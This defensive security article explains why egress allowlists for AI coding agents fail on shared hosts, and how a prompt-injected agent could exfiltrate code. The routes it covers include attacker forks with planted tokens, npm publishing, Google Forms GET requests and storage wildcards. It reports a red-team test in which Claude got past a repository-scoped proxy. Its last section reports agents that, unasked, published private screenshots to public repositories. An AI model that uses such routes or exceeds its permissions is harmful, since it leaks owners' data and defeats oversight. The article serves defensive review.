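# Data exfiltration through allowlisted hosts: git remotes, logging endpoints and attacker-controlled forks

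## What an egress allowlist checks and what it cannot see

An egress allowlist names the outside hosts that a program may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks every other connection. Organisations apply these lists to programs they cannot fully trust with their data. The two that matter here are AI coding agents, which read a codebase and run commands in it, and build jobs, which compile and test software automatically after each change. The aim is usually to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data to a place where someone unauthorised can read it.

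An allowlist does this well when the attacker must receive the data on their own server, since that server's name is not on the list. It does much worse when the attacker can open an account with a listed service. For example, github.com, the address of the code-hosting company GitHub, is a shared host, meaning a single hostname used by many unrelated customers. A rule that permits github.com to allow access to one customer's repositories also allows access to everyone else's.

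Suppose a company called Acme has a coding agent at work on its private repository, acme/app. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network destinations it can reach. Acme's sandbox permits four destinations:

- github.com, where the agent fetches code and pushes its changes
- a logging service that collects the application's error reports
- a package registry that supplies third-party libraries
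- the model provider's API, without which the agent cannot run at all

This list is reasonable. Docker sells a sandbox that runs agents in small virtual machines, and the "Balanced" preset in its *Local policy* allows similar kinds of hosts: AI provider APIs, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. More than the source code is at risk. In the sandbox built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials.

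### Why agents and build jobs have allowlists

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something an AI agent reads, such as a bug report or a library's documentation, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A malicious dependency is a library containing hostile code, which runs when a build installs or uses the library, even if no AI model is involved. Either attack lets an outsider decide what runs inside Acme's sandbox, with the sandbox's files and whatever network access it has. The outsider then needs only an outbound connection to steal data.

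Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity claims in *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners* (2026) that the most damaging recent attacks on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build jobs, all used that last step. StepSecurity makes the egress filter the post announces. GitHub has less reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own product, and its security roadmap for Actions (GitHub, 2026) also lists exfiltration through unrestricted network access among the problems to fix. GitHub plans enforceable network boundaries for the machines that run the jobs. It already has a firewall for its Copilot coding agent, on the grounds that unexpected behaviour or malicious instructions could leak code. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* adds that a sandbox should also keep an agent from loading malicious code from outside.

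Other defences try to stop the hostile instruction from getting in or taking effect. A scanner may catch the bad package, or the model may ignore the planted text. The allowlist is for when these defences fail, so it must not depend on the model's judgement. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace (a private view of the network) with no outside connection except through a proxy it cannot control. The operating system enforces this boundary on the running process, so it holds, as Anthropic writes, "regardless of what the model chose to run". Docker's *AI governance* also says that enforcement happens outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot change the rules.

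The alternative is to have a person approve each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve, and reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use. With people reviewing fewer commands, security depends more on the allowlist.

An allowlist's protection depends partly on the sandbox's default network policy, which a reviewer should look up. Sandboxes from the hosting company Vercel have unrestricted internet access until someone sets a policy. Docker's terminology has also been misleading. An early 2026 edition of Docker's *Network policies* used "allowlist mode" for a policy that allows everything except named exceptions, and "denylist mode" for the reverse. Docker has since replaced that edition, and according to its *Default security posture*, its local sandboxes now block outbound TCP traffic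 (which carries web requests, git and SSH) unless a rule allows the destination.

An allowlist may not cover all of an agent's network traffic, so its coverage is also worth looking up. Claude Code's domain list applies to shell commands. The agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent extra tools) run outside the sandbox.

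### The three places to enforce a rule

Acme's sandbox makes two git pushes over HTTPS, each sending commits to another copy of a repository. One goes to acme/app, as Acme intends. The other goes to stranger/notes, a repository on the same service owned by someone Acme doesn't know.

**IP address.** An IP rule matches a connection's numerical address and port. It can list single addresses or CIDR ranges, which are blocks of neighbouring addresses such as 10.0.0.0/8. Both pushes go to GitHub's addresses on port 443, so the rule treats them the same. IP rules often can't even separate one service from another because, as Vercel points out, a handful of addresses can serve thousands of domains. They are still useful for keeping a sandbox off a company's internal network and for systems whose traffic carries no readable hostname.

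Most current products check the **hostname**. HTTPS uses an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the client and server exchange a few messages, the handshake, before encrypting what follows. The client's first message normally includes the hostname unencrypted, and Vercel's firewall reads it there. Claude Code's proxy gets the hostname from the client's request to connect to a named host. Either method can detect that something in the sandbox is trying to reach github.com, and can also measure how much data goes out and when.

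The URL path, headers, credential and commits are all encrypted. On github.com, a repository's owner and name are in the URL path, so the hostname check can't distinguish a push to acme/app from a push to stranger/notes, and it allows both.

Some services put the customer's name in the hostname. One of Vercel's examples permits a single storage bucket, my-bucket.s3.amazonaws.com, and a hostname rule can distinguish that bucket from all others at Amazon. A wildcard rule loses this distinction. Since version 0.35.0, Docker's Balanced preset has included every name under blob.core.windows.net, where each customer of Microsoft's Azure storage service has a subdomain.

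To check the HTTP request itself, a proxy has to perform TLS termination, which means it decrypts the traffic, inspects the request, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The sandbox must trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls, or its programs will reject the connection. The proxy can then read the method (whether the request fetches or submits something), the path, the headers and the body. One push has a path that begins with /acme/app and the other a path that begins with /stranger/notes. This is the first level at which the two pushes differ, so a path rule can permit one and refuse the other. The drawback is that the proxy handles all the traffic in plain text.

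NVIDIA describes this arrangement for its agent sandbox, where the proxy terminates TLS on endpoints that the policy marks as REST (a common style of web API) and checks each request's method and path against the rules. Docker now offers both levels in one product. In Docker's *Policy concepts*, a network rule matches only the destination host, while an HTTP rule also names a method and a path. When an HTTP rule applies, the proxy decides on each request instead of once per connection, and it blocks any connection it cannot inspect. The organisation-wide rules in Docker's *Organization network access policies* can also match query parameters.

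| Level | What the checker can read of a push to acme/app | What it can read of a push to stranger/notes |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A GitHub address, port 443 | A GitHub address, port 443 |
| Hostname | github.com, port 443 | github.com, port 443 |
| Decrypted request | github.com, with a path under /acme/app | github.com, with a path under /stranger/notes |

A proxy can decrypt a request without checking it, and I expect this to mislead more reviewers than anything else in the table.

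A proxy that decrypts HTTPS checks only what its rules cover. Docker's early 2026 proxy terminated TLS by default, but its policies matched only hosts and addresses, and Docker said the filtering did not inspect content. Under Docker's current rules, a plain network rule for github.com still allows every method and path on the host. Claude Code has an experimental setting that terminates TLS so that the proxy can swap placeholder credentials for real ones, but according to Anthropic, it adds no content filtering.

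Two gaps remain at this level. Git can also push over SSH, which is encrypted and carries no HTTP method or path, so Docker's HTTP rules never match it. In Claude Code, a domain entry without a port number covers every port on the host, which on Linux also lets git connect over SSH.

An allowlist also cannot determine from a request who owns the destination. The path identifies a repository such as acme/app, but a person has to write into the rule that Acme owns it. On Acme's other permitted services, the path may not even identify the account. Customers of a logging service or a model API commonly send their requests to the same path, and the key inside the request determines whose account receives the data.

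### What the vendors warn about

Anthropic's documentation warns that "allowing broad domains such as github.com can create paths for data exfiltration." The early 2026 edition of Docker's documentation explained that github.com includes user-generated content and that agents could use it as a channel for exfiltration. Docker's later *Policies* keeps the remark about user-generated content but omits exfiltration, and it advises readers to allow only domains they trust with their data.

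That advice is hard for Acme to apply. Acme trusts GitHub with its data, which is why it hosts acme/app there, but it has no reason to trust every other account holder on github.com. Acme can't make that distinction in a list of domains.

Removing the entry is rarely an option either. Both Docker pages include github.com in their sample lists for package installation, and the older page presents its list as suitable for "strict control". GitHub's firewall for Copilot always allows the hosts that the agent uses to interact with GitHub. Vercel suggests denying all network access when an agent works on private data. Acme's agent does work on private data, but it would lose its connection to the model without network access.

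The warnings also qualify some of the vendors' broader claims. When it announced the sandbox, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code could not "phone home to an attacker's server". A correctly enforced allowlist supports that claim for a server under the attacker's own hostname, but not for an attacker's account on github.com. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code, announced in the same post, sends git traffic through a separate proxy that checks the repository and branch, so the company evidently did not think checking the hostname was enough there. The University of Cambridge's guidance on using Docker's product, *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*, also warns that an agent with access to an allowlisted service can still misuse that access.

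### The wrong host and the wrong account

Data can get past an allowlist in two ways, which need different fixes. In the first, a wrong-host failure, traffic reaches a host that is not on the list. This can happen because the default was to allow traffic or because the tool ran outside the sandbox. Anthropic and Docker both acknowledge that a check based only on the hostname can also be wrong about where a connection ends.

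In a wrong-account failure, traffic goes to an allowlisted host but ends up in someone else's account. Every component has worked as designed. For example, if the policy allows github.com, sending data to another person's GitHub account complies with it.

Anthropic covers both problems in a single warning and, for readers who need stronger guarantees, recommends a custom proxy that terminates TLS and inspects traffic. Such a proxy can catch a misleading hostname by comparing the host named in the decrypted request with the host it approved. It can also read which account a push is going to, but if its rule still checks only for github.com, the push to stranger/notes goes through as before.

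The two failures also look different to anyone monitoring the sandbox. When a sandboxed command tries a host that is not on the list, Claude Code either refuses the connection or asks whether to allow it, and Docker's log records a blocked request. A push to the wrong account triggers no refusal or prompt, and no blocked request is logged. The log in Docker's early 2026 edition grouped requests by sandbox and host, and showed the matching rule, the time of the last request and a running count. Both of Acme's pushes would appear on the same line, as allowed traffic to github.com.

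## Reviewing each allowed host before permitting it

A domain list cannot distinguish Acme's account on a host from a stranger's, so whoever approves an entry has to first find out what strangers can do on that host. Five questions cover most cases.

1. **Can anyone open an account there?** If only the operator can put things on the host, as on a software maker's download server, skip to question 4.
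2. **Does the host accept writes?** A write is a request that leaves data with the service, such as an upload, a commit or a log entry. If the host takes none, skip to question 4.
3. **Who picks the account or project that receives them?** The entry fails if the program in the sandbox can pick, by naming the destination in its request or by sending a key that determines it.
4. **Can a read request carry data to a page whose owner sees the request?** If so, the entry fails even if the host refuses every write.
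5. **Does a wildcard cover names that any customer can register?** If so, the entry fails, because one of those customers may be the attacker.

Most of this comes from PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide to the hosts that companies commonly permit for AI agents. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when allowlists look dangerous, and it describes possible exfiltration routes without saying how often anyone has used them. The routes follow from how the services work, which a reviewer can check. PromptArmor also asks whether an untrusted party controls the domain. A reviewer should reject an unknown person's website on that basis before asking any of the five questions.

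### A package registry that accepts uploads

Acme's agent installs JavaScript libraries from registry.npmjs.org, the server behind the npm package registry. The same hostname also handles publishing, and anyone can open a free npm account and publish a package. The publishing request contains the package name and an account token, so the program sending it determines where the data goes. PromptArmor warns that a prompt injection could lead an agent to publish sensitive data in a package the attacker can read.

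An attacker can exfiltrate data through npm even if Acme's sandbox holds no npm token, by putting a token for their own account in the injected text. This kind of foreign credential, a key for an account that doesn't belong to Acme, works on any service that accepts authenticated writes. Having Acme's own token in the sandbox is no safer, since anyone can read a public package under Acme's name. A reviewer therefore has to check both who owns the account and who can read what is written to it.

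Some registries use different hostnames for downloads and uploads. PyPI, the main registry for Python, serves package files from files.pythonhosted.org and takes uploads at upload.pypi.org. An allowlist that includes only the download host lets an agent install Python packages but not publish them to PyPI. An overly broad wildcard can allow uploads as well. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, its Claude Science application, which runs analysis code for researchers, permits `*.pypi.org`. That pattern includes the upload host.

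PyPI's test registry accepts uploads at test.pypi.org, the same hostname that serves its package index. Anyone can open an account there too, and few agents need access to it.

### A form that a read request can fill in

A read request can leak data even when uploads are blocked. A program fetching a web page sends the page's address, which can include text the program has added. On most sites, only the operator's logs record that text. The risk is greater where the operator passes it on to a customer.

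PromptArmor's example is docs.google.com, which companies permit so that agents can read their documents. The same hostname serves Google Forms, whose links can contain pre-filled answers. PromptArmor says an attacker can use such a link to collect data through a GET request, the HTTP method for fetching a page. The data goes to the form's owner, who can be anyone with a Google account.

A reviewer can't identify this kind of feature from the hostname alone. The "docs" in Google's hostname suggests documents, so the reviewer has to look up what else Google serves there. The general test is whether a customer of the service can see what visitors send. Forms show customers this data by design, and so does any service that gives customers their own web server, since a server's owner can read its request log. PromptArmor's case involves Microsoft's Azure, where a customer can rent a virtual machine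 and choose a public name for it under cloudapp.azure.com.

### A wildcard over storage names

Developers often add `*.amazonaws.com` to the allowlist because an agent needs one bucket, a customer's named container in Amazon's S3 storage service. But any Amazon customer can create a bucket, and its name can become the first part of a hostname under amazonaws.com, so the wildcard also matches an attacker's bucket. PromptArmor gives the same warning about `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which covers Azure's storage accounts.

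Allowing an exact hostname avoids this only if the program puts the bucket's name in the hostname. The name can also appear in the URL path after a shared hostname such as s3.amazonaws.com, where a domain rule cannot match it.

Claude Science's sandbox always blocks the common storage hostnames of Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, which require the bucket name in the path, and no user or configuration file can lift the block. Users can still add a bucket whose name is in the hostname. Anthropic's blocklist of common destinations for moving data out of an organisation includes the path-based storage hostnames, anonymous file-upload and paste sites, services that forward traffic through a tunnel, and chat endpoints that accept posts without an account.

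A reviewer should also check whether an entry without a wildcard covers subdomains, because products differ. In Docker's sandbox, example.com does not match subdomains. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, GitHub says that a custom entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. If Acme copied a Docker entry for pypi.org into Copilot's settings, the entry would also permit PyPI's upload host, which is on a subdomain.

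### Sorting Anthropic's default list

Anthropic runs Claude Code sessions in cloud environments, which are virtual machines whose network access the customer configures. A new environment starts with a setting called "Allow package managers" switched on, which permits a long default list of hosts that goes well beyond package managers. The table sorts 131 of the list's entries, taken from the current edition of Anthropic's documentation.

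| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only downloads, documentation and company websites | 87 | download.docker.com, releases.hashicorp.com, nodejs.org |
| Shared hosts that accept writes | 41 | gitlab.com, registry-1.docker.io, anaconda.org |
| Wildcards over customer-owned names | 3 | `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com`, `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com` |

Each line of the list counts as one entry, so github.com and www.github.com are two. A host is in the middle group if outsiders can open an account with the service and the host accepts what they send. Doubtful cases went there too, including sign-in pages such as accounts.google.com. A wildcard is in the last group only if customers' names appear in the hostnames it matches. The sorting is based on each service's purpose, not on test uploads, so another reviewer might move a few entries.

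The 131 entries omit the package registries for JavaScript, Python, Ruby, Rust and several smaller languages, as well as the hosts for Linux distributions and configuration schemas. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, from July 2026, lists 70 such hosts, and npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io are still permitted by default according to the current documentation. All four accept packages from the public. Counting the 70 hosts would add to the middle group, though many of them, such as archive.ubuntu.com, only serve downloads.

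Of the 41 shared hosts, eleven are for code hosting, eight for container registries, eight for cloud platforms, and seven for publishing software in other ways. Four belong to the monitoring companies Datadog and Honeycomb, and three are Anthropic's own services.

The three wildcards matter most, although they are a small share of the entries. `*.amazonaws.com` alone permits every bucket that Amazon's customers address by hostname. The wildcards also make some narrower entries redundant. For example, removing `storage.googleapis.com` would change nothing while `*.googleapis.com` stayed on the list.

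Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain the wildcards. The likely reason is convenience, since package and container registries often keep their files in rented storage and redirect downloads to it. The Cloudflare wildcard was not on the July 2026 list, so a customer who reviewed the defaults then now has a route to other people's storage that the review did not cover. Oddly, Anthropic permits these names by default in one product but treats the same providers' common storage addresses as exfiltration routes in another.

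The 87 entries in the first group need less attention, but they aren't all harmless. Seven are GitHub hosts that serve files, and raw.githubusercontent.com will serve a file from anyone's public repository. PromptArmor points out that an attacker can use such files to send an agent further instructions. These five questions don't cover that risk because they only deal with outgoing data.

#### Traffic that does not follow the list

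Whatever network access the customer has chosen, Anthropic sends all GitHub operations in these environments through a separate proxy, which also keeps the user's real GitHub credentials out of the virtual machine. The github.com entry is therefore a poor guide to what a session can do on GitHub, and removing it from the allowlist would not block access. Files from raw.githubusercontent.com are an exception because they come through the general proxy and depend on the allowlist.

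Two other kinds of traffic also need review because they don't require an allowlist entry. The first involves a "network secret", an API key that a customer stores and Anthropic's proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. With a few exceptions, such as public package registries, sessions can then reach the hosts named on that secret even if the allowlist would refuse them. Storing a key for a new service therefore adds a host, and the reviewer should ask the same questions about it. The second is traffic from MCP connectors, which goes through Anthropic's servers.

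### How Copilot and Codex differ

GitHub's default allowlist for Copilot is more exact about cloud storage. The *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of GitHub's allowlist reference, lists twenty separate Azure storage accounts for the files that GitHub's build jobs produce. For Google, it permits particular paths, such as storage.googleapis.com/pub-packages/ for Dart libraries, so buckets outside those paths remain blocked. It has no wildcard covering all of Amazon's, Google's or Azure's storage.

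Customers can write path rules like this themselves. In GitHub's example, a rule for one project's URL on a company package server allows access to that path and everything below it, but not to the neighbouring project. A path rule for Acme's bucket would work the same way.

Copilot's list still includes registry.npmjs.org, rubygems.org and crates.io, which all accept uploads from anyone with an account. It leaves out Datadog and Honeycomb, but its .NET entries include dc.services.visualstudio.com, which receives telemetry for Microsoft's monitoring customers.

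OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, has no internet access by default while it works in the cloud. A customer who turns on access can start from an empty allowlist, permit everything, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in that preset, and the later Chinese edition, *智能体互联网访问*, lists the same 71.

The preset includes google.com and azure.com, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether these entries cover subdomains. If they do, google.com permits Google Forms, and azure.com permits any virtual machine with a name under cloudapp.azure.com. The list contains evidence for both readings. It includes pythonhosted.org but not files.pythonhosted.org, where Python packages are stored, which only makes sense if subdomains are covered. Yet it includes both microsoft.com and packages.microsoft.com, and the second would then be unnecessary. Acme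 should test a harmless subdomain before relying on either reading.

These broad entries spread from product to product. The default list of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is close to OpenAI's and adds amazonaws.com.

Codex also lets the customer restrict requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD (which fetches only a page's headers) and OPTIONS (which checks what a server supports). This blocks the write methods needed to publish a package, so npm can stay on the list. But a GET request can still fill in some forms. Because google.com is in the preset, data could reach a stranger's form even if the method limit and the domain list were both working correctly.

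| | Claude Code cloud environments | Copilot cloud agent | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's access by default | Default list | Recommended list | None |
| Cloud storage in the vendor's list | Wildcards over customers' names | Exact names and paths | azure.com, with subdomains unclear |
| What a customer's rule can specify | Domain | Domain or URL path | Domain, plus a limit on methods |
| Setup steps before the agent starts | Follow the environment's network setting | Outside the firewall | Full internet access |

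The last row matters because a malicious dependency can run as soon as a setup step installs it. In Copilot and Codex, that happens before the allowlist takes effect. Copilot's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

### What to do with an entry that fails

**Removing the host** is the only choice that closes every route through it, but it also stops any work that depends on the host. Copilot makes this easy to notice by adding a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. In Codex, Acme can install libraries during setup and leave the agent offline, as long as the agent never needs a new library during a task.

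Removing a host takes more work in Anthropic's cloud environments, where the defaults can't be removed individually. To drop `*.amazonaws.com`, Acme has to switch off all the defaults and enter the domains it needs by hand. Other companies' instructions may conflict with this. For example, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tells customers with restricted environments to keep Anthropic's defaults and add CodeRabbit's domains.

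A less strict alternative to removing a host is to block it until a person approves it. OpenAI runs Codex internally under a policy that permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Approval requests interrupt the user and bring back approval fatigue.

**Replacing the entry with an exact name** suits wildcards. Acme can swap `*.amazonaws.com` for the full hostname of its own bucket if its tools put the bucket name in the hostname. Exact lists need more upkeep because they are long and a download can fail when a service moves its files.

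GitHub's Copilot list names those twenty storage accounts individually, but GitHub's *Network Permissions*, written for its Agentic Workflows product, recommends group names such as "python" over individual domains because they are easier to maintain. With a group name, the reviewer has to look up which hosts it contains and check again when GitHub changes them. An exact name does not help with npm or Google Forms, where every customer uses the same hostname.

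Acme can set up an **internal mirror**, a server that supplies copies of public packages, so that the sandbox no longer needs the public registry. Someone has to run the server, keep it current and decide which packages it may fetch.

A mirror offers no protection while the public registry it replaces is still on the allowlist. When a company sets up a Python mirror, Claude Science automatically removes the three PyPI entries from its sandbox allowlist, but npm, GitHub and the other entries remain, and a user can add PyPI back. Anthropic also says that Claude Science contacts the mirror directly when it builds an environment, so those downloads won't appear in the company's proxy logs.

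A host can stay on the allowlist under a narrower rule. For example, a read-only rule allows installing packages from npm but blocks publishing them. Superconductor, a service for running coding agents, makes each new domain a customer adds read-only by default, and the customer has to untick a box to permit writes. If a host needs both reads and writes, a path rule can limit them to Acme's own account, as long as the path identifies the account.

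For HTTPS traffic, either rule requires TLS termination, and some tools will break. Git sends a POST request when it fetches code over HTTPS, so a rule limited to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS blocks fetches as well as pushes. Some tools have trouble with a proxy even without such a rule. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, is listed by Anthropic as having known problems fetching packages through Anthropic's security proxy.

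I would keep npm under a read-only rule, allow Acme's storage bucket only by its exact name, and remove docs.google.com unless the agent needs it for a task. github.com fails for the same reason as npm, but a read-only rule wouldn't work there because Acme's agent has to push to it.

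## How a permitted git host reaches an attacker's fork

Whether a push to github.com leaks anything depends on which repository receives it and who can read that repository.

### Remotes, forks and pushes

Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records the state of the project's files at one moment, and git names it by a hash, a long string computed from the commit's contents. Anyone who clones a repository normally gets the whole chain. Acme's agent therefore holds the current code of acme/app and every earlier version, including files deleted years ago.

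A git remote is the address of another copy of a repository. Cloning acme/app saves its address under the name "origin", and an ordinary push goes there. That address is one line in a configuration file in the agent's working copy, so any program that can edit the agent's files can change it. The agent can also push to an address that isn't in the file, so the configured remotes show a reviewer only where pushes usually go.

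Fetching copies commits from a remote repository, and pushing sends them to one. Git doesn't require the local and remote repositories to be related, so a push can copy Acme's entire history into an empty repository if the server accepts it.

A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub keeps under another account. Open-source projects depend on forks because most contributors can't write to the original. A contributor pushes to their own fork, then opens a pull request, which asks the project's owners to merge the change. Forking is a feature of the hosting service, and git treats a fork like any other remote.

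An outsider can fork any of Acme's public repositories or create an empty repository, and either can receive commits from acme/app. The outsider can't fork acme/app itself, because GitHub lets people fork only repositories they can read.

### What git sends over HTTPS

Before a push, the git client asks the server for its references, which are the repository's branches and tags, each with the hash of the commit it points to. The client compares these hashes with its own history to work out which commits the server lacks. It sends those commits in a second request, along with the name of each branch to update and that branch's old and new hashes.

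On the server, git-receive-pack accepts a push and git-upload-pack serves a fetch. Both names describe the exchange from the server's side, so "upload" means that the server is sending data to the client.

| Exchange | HTTP method | End of the URL path | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| List references | GET | /info/refs | The client names the service it wants, and the server describes what it has |
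| Fetch | POST | /git-upload-pack | The client lists the commits it wants, and the server returns them |
| Push | POST | /git-receive-pack | The client sends branch updates and new commits |

When current git clients fetch, they use version 2 of git's protocol, in which the GET request returns only a list of the server's features and the client asks for the references in a POST to git-upload-pack. Pushes still follow the older pattern, in which the GET request returns the references.

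In all these requests, the repository's name appears only in the URL path, just before the endings in the table. The body of a push contains branch names, hashes and compressed files, with no field for the repository or its owner. The account appears only in the credential, which is sent in a header. GitHub's *Incident Report* (2016), about a fault that misrouted some git operations, explains that when someone clones or pulls, GitHub's git proxy uses the credential to identify the user and confirms that this user may read the requested repository. A push requires write permission.

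Pushes of the same commits to acme/app and stranger/notes differ only in the repository path and perhaps the credential. GitHub checks that the credential allows writing to the path, but it can't check whether Acme wanted the push.

### Four places the data can go

Suppose an attacker has taken control of the agent through a prompt injection or a malicious dependency, and the agent has already read acme/app. The code can reach four kinds of destination without leaving GitHub:

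- **A: the project's own private repository.** The agent pushes to acme/app with Acme's credential, as Acme intends.
- **B: the developer's own account.** The agent pushes to a fork there, or creates a new public repository, with the developer's credential.
- **C: the attacker's account.** The agent pushes to a repository or fork that the attacker owns, with a credential that the attacker supplied.
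- **D: a public place in Acme's own organisation.** The agent puts the data in an issue, a comment or a pull request that outsiders can read.

Even the intended push to acme/app carries a risk. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* (Haulos), written by the developer of an agent sandbox called Airut, points out that an agent able to push can add or alter a GitHub Actions workflow. The workflow then runs on another machine, which may have unrestricted network access and the repository's secrets. Acme's sandbox has no control over that machine, even if it enforces its own allowlist perfectly, so Acme also needs either an egress rule for its build jobs or a person who approves workflow changes before they run.

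A careful hostname rule would not reliably block the other three destinations. Git traffic uses github.com, but programs normally create repositories and post issues through api.github.com, the address of GitHub's programming interface. An agent that opens pull requests needs both hosts, and allowing both opens all four destinations. If Acme permits only github.com, the agent can still push to any existing repository, which is all that an attacker with a prepared repository needs.

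### What a limited token stops

The other common defence is a narrower credential. GitHub can issue tokens that work only for chosen repositories and kinds of action. If Acme gives its agent a token limited to acme/app, GitHub rejects an attempt to use it to push to the developer's fork or create a repository in the developer's account. That closes destination B, provided the sandbox has no other credential belonging to the developer.

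This condition is easy to miss because a developer who runs an agent on a laptop has often signed in to GitHub's command-line tool, gh, and the saved login may allow everything the developer can do. Where sandboxed commands can read credential files, as they can by default in Claude Code, putting a limited token in the agent's settings protects little, because a hostile program can use the saved login instead. Haulos notes that personal access tokens, the easiest kind to start with, can let an agent create a new public repository.

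A limited token has no effect on a push to the attacker's account, since the attacker's credential makes that push.

Haulos gave his agent a token for two repositories in his own organisation, and his proxy also restricted one of GitHub's APIs to those repositories by URL path. He had Claude test the sandbox every night. After a number of rounds, Claude opened an issue in a third repository through GitHub's GraphQL API, which uses the same URL path for every repository.

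According to Haulos, this happened because the third repository was public, and GitHub lets any authenticated user or app open issues in public repositories, regardless of the token's limit. Claude had first attributed it to how broadly the app was installed in the organisation.

An attacker's public repository outside Acme's organisation also accepts issues, so an agent could use Acme's own limited token to post data where the attacker can read it. The attacker would not need to supply a credential. Haulos tested one system and doubts that this is most teams' biggest security gap, but his result shows that a token's repository list does not reliably indicate where the token can write.

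| Destination | Hostname rule permitting GitHub | Token limited to acme/app |
|---|---|---|
| A: acme/app | Allows it, as intended | Allows it, as intended |
| B: the developer's account | Allows it | Stops it, if no broader credential is in reach |
| C: the attacker's account | Allows it | Has no effect |
| D: a public issue or pull request | Allows it | May still allow issues in public repositories |

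Limiting the token's scope is more useful for restricting what the agent can read. An agent whose token covers one private repository can't fetch the other private ones, so a successful attack exposes less data.

### Why the attacker's own credential matters most

The core of the attacker-controlled-fork problem is that GitHub handles a push to the attacker's account like any other push. As in the npm example, the attacker plants a token for their own account. The token is valid and the account has permission to write to the repository named in the path, so GitHub accepts the push.

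Acme's GitHub settings apply only to its own accounts and repositories. The attacker's token will still work even if Acme shortens the life of its own tokens, forbids its staff to fork private code and requires a second factor at sign-in. Acme's audit log won't show the push, because the log covers activity in Acme's organisation and the push involves neither Acme's account nor its repository. If the attacker keeps the receiving repository private, Acme can't find the stolen code by searching GitHub.

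Using a fork makes the push look more normal, though it doesn't add any ability to this attack. Suppose Acme also publishes an open-source library at acme/sdk and the attacker forks it as stranger/sdk. Someone skimming a log sees a familiar repository name, and outside contributors are supposed to push to forks.

The amount of data looks normal too. The fork already contains the library's history, so the client compares references and sends only the new commits. Even if the agent has copied a private configuration file into one of them, the whole push may be a few kilobytes. Sending all of acme/app to an empty repository would be a much larger transfer, which someone monitoring traffic might notice. A rule against forks wouldn't block that transfer, however, and volume monitoring would miss the small file.

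The two pushes differ in path and token, so a proxy that decrypts the request can stop the push to the attacker's fork by refusing either paths outside Acme's repositories or tokens that Acme didn't issue. Neither check covers git over SSH, which uses an SSH key instead of a token.

### Nx and Shai-Hulud: public repositories in victims' accounts

Two attacks on npm packages in 2025 used destination B on a large scale. According to the Nx maintainers' security advisory, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on 26 August 2025. The code searched each victim's computer for credentials and posted them to a public GitHub repository under the victim's own account. The attackers could then collect the data without running a server, and anyone else who found the repository could read it too.

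The cloud-security company Wiz later counted 2,180 affected accounts and 7,200 affected repositories over the whole attack. Most of the repositories came from a later phase, in which the attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public. Once they had a token, no egress control on the victim's computer could have stopped them, because the code was already on GitHub and they only changed its visibility. They could not have done this with a token that lacked permission to administer the repository.

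Shai-Hulud was a worm that spread through npm packages, using any npm credentials it found to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitHub says it learned of the attack on 14 September 2025, and it removed more than 500 compromised packages from npm.

According to an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the worm sent stolen credentials to an address the attacker controlled and also uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named "Shai-Hulud". An allowlist that included GitHub's API but not the attacker's address would have blocked the first upload and allowed the second.

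A second wave followed in November 2025. Wiz found more than 25,000 repositories holding stolen data across about 350 users. It also found one victim's secrets in an unrelated victim's repository. If the worm found no usable GitHub credential on a machine, it could look up one it had stolen and published earlier and use it to upload the data.

This comes close to destination C. The upload used a credential foreign to the company that lost its data, so no limit on that company's own GitHub tokens would have blocked it. However, the account belonged to another victim, and the repository was public. None of the 2025 and 2026 incidents described in this section is a confirmed case of the plain form, in which an agent pushes private code to an account the attacker opened. Acme should still plan for this route because it uses only ordinary GitHub features.

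### Thirteen thousand screenshots and no attacker

Data can also reach the developer's account without any hostile code. On 29 September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had published internal screenshots on GitHub while doing ordinary work. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts over 13,000 images in over 900 repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the number of organisations as 343.

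Each case Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change worked. Reviewers wanted before-and-after pictures. GitHub's image upload for pull requests worked only in a web browser, and the agents were working from the command line, so some of them created a public repository and put the images there.

Glow reproduced this in a test with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, on a private repository containing a Minesweeper game. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not show reviewers an image stored in a private repository, because its image service fetches images without signing in. The agent also understood that it should add no extra files to the project, so it created a new public repository for two screenshots. It explained GitHub's behaviour in detail but did not ask who else would be able to see the screenshots.

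In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so Acme could audit every repository in its organisation and not find them. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the published screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. The agent had run on an employee's laptop, and the images were still public when Glow got in touch.

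About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large companies, the agent had found the tool on its own. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved public uploading as a reusable skill within a week and then published over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

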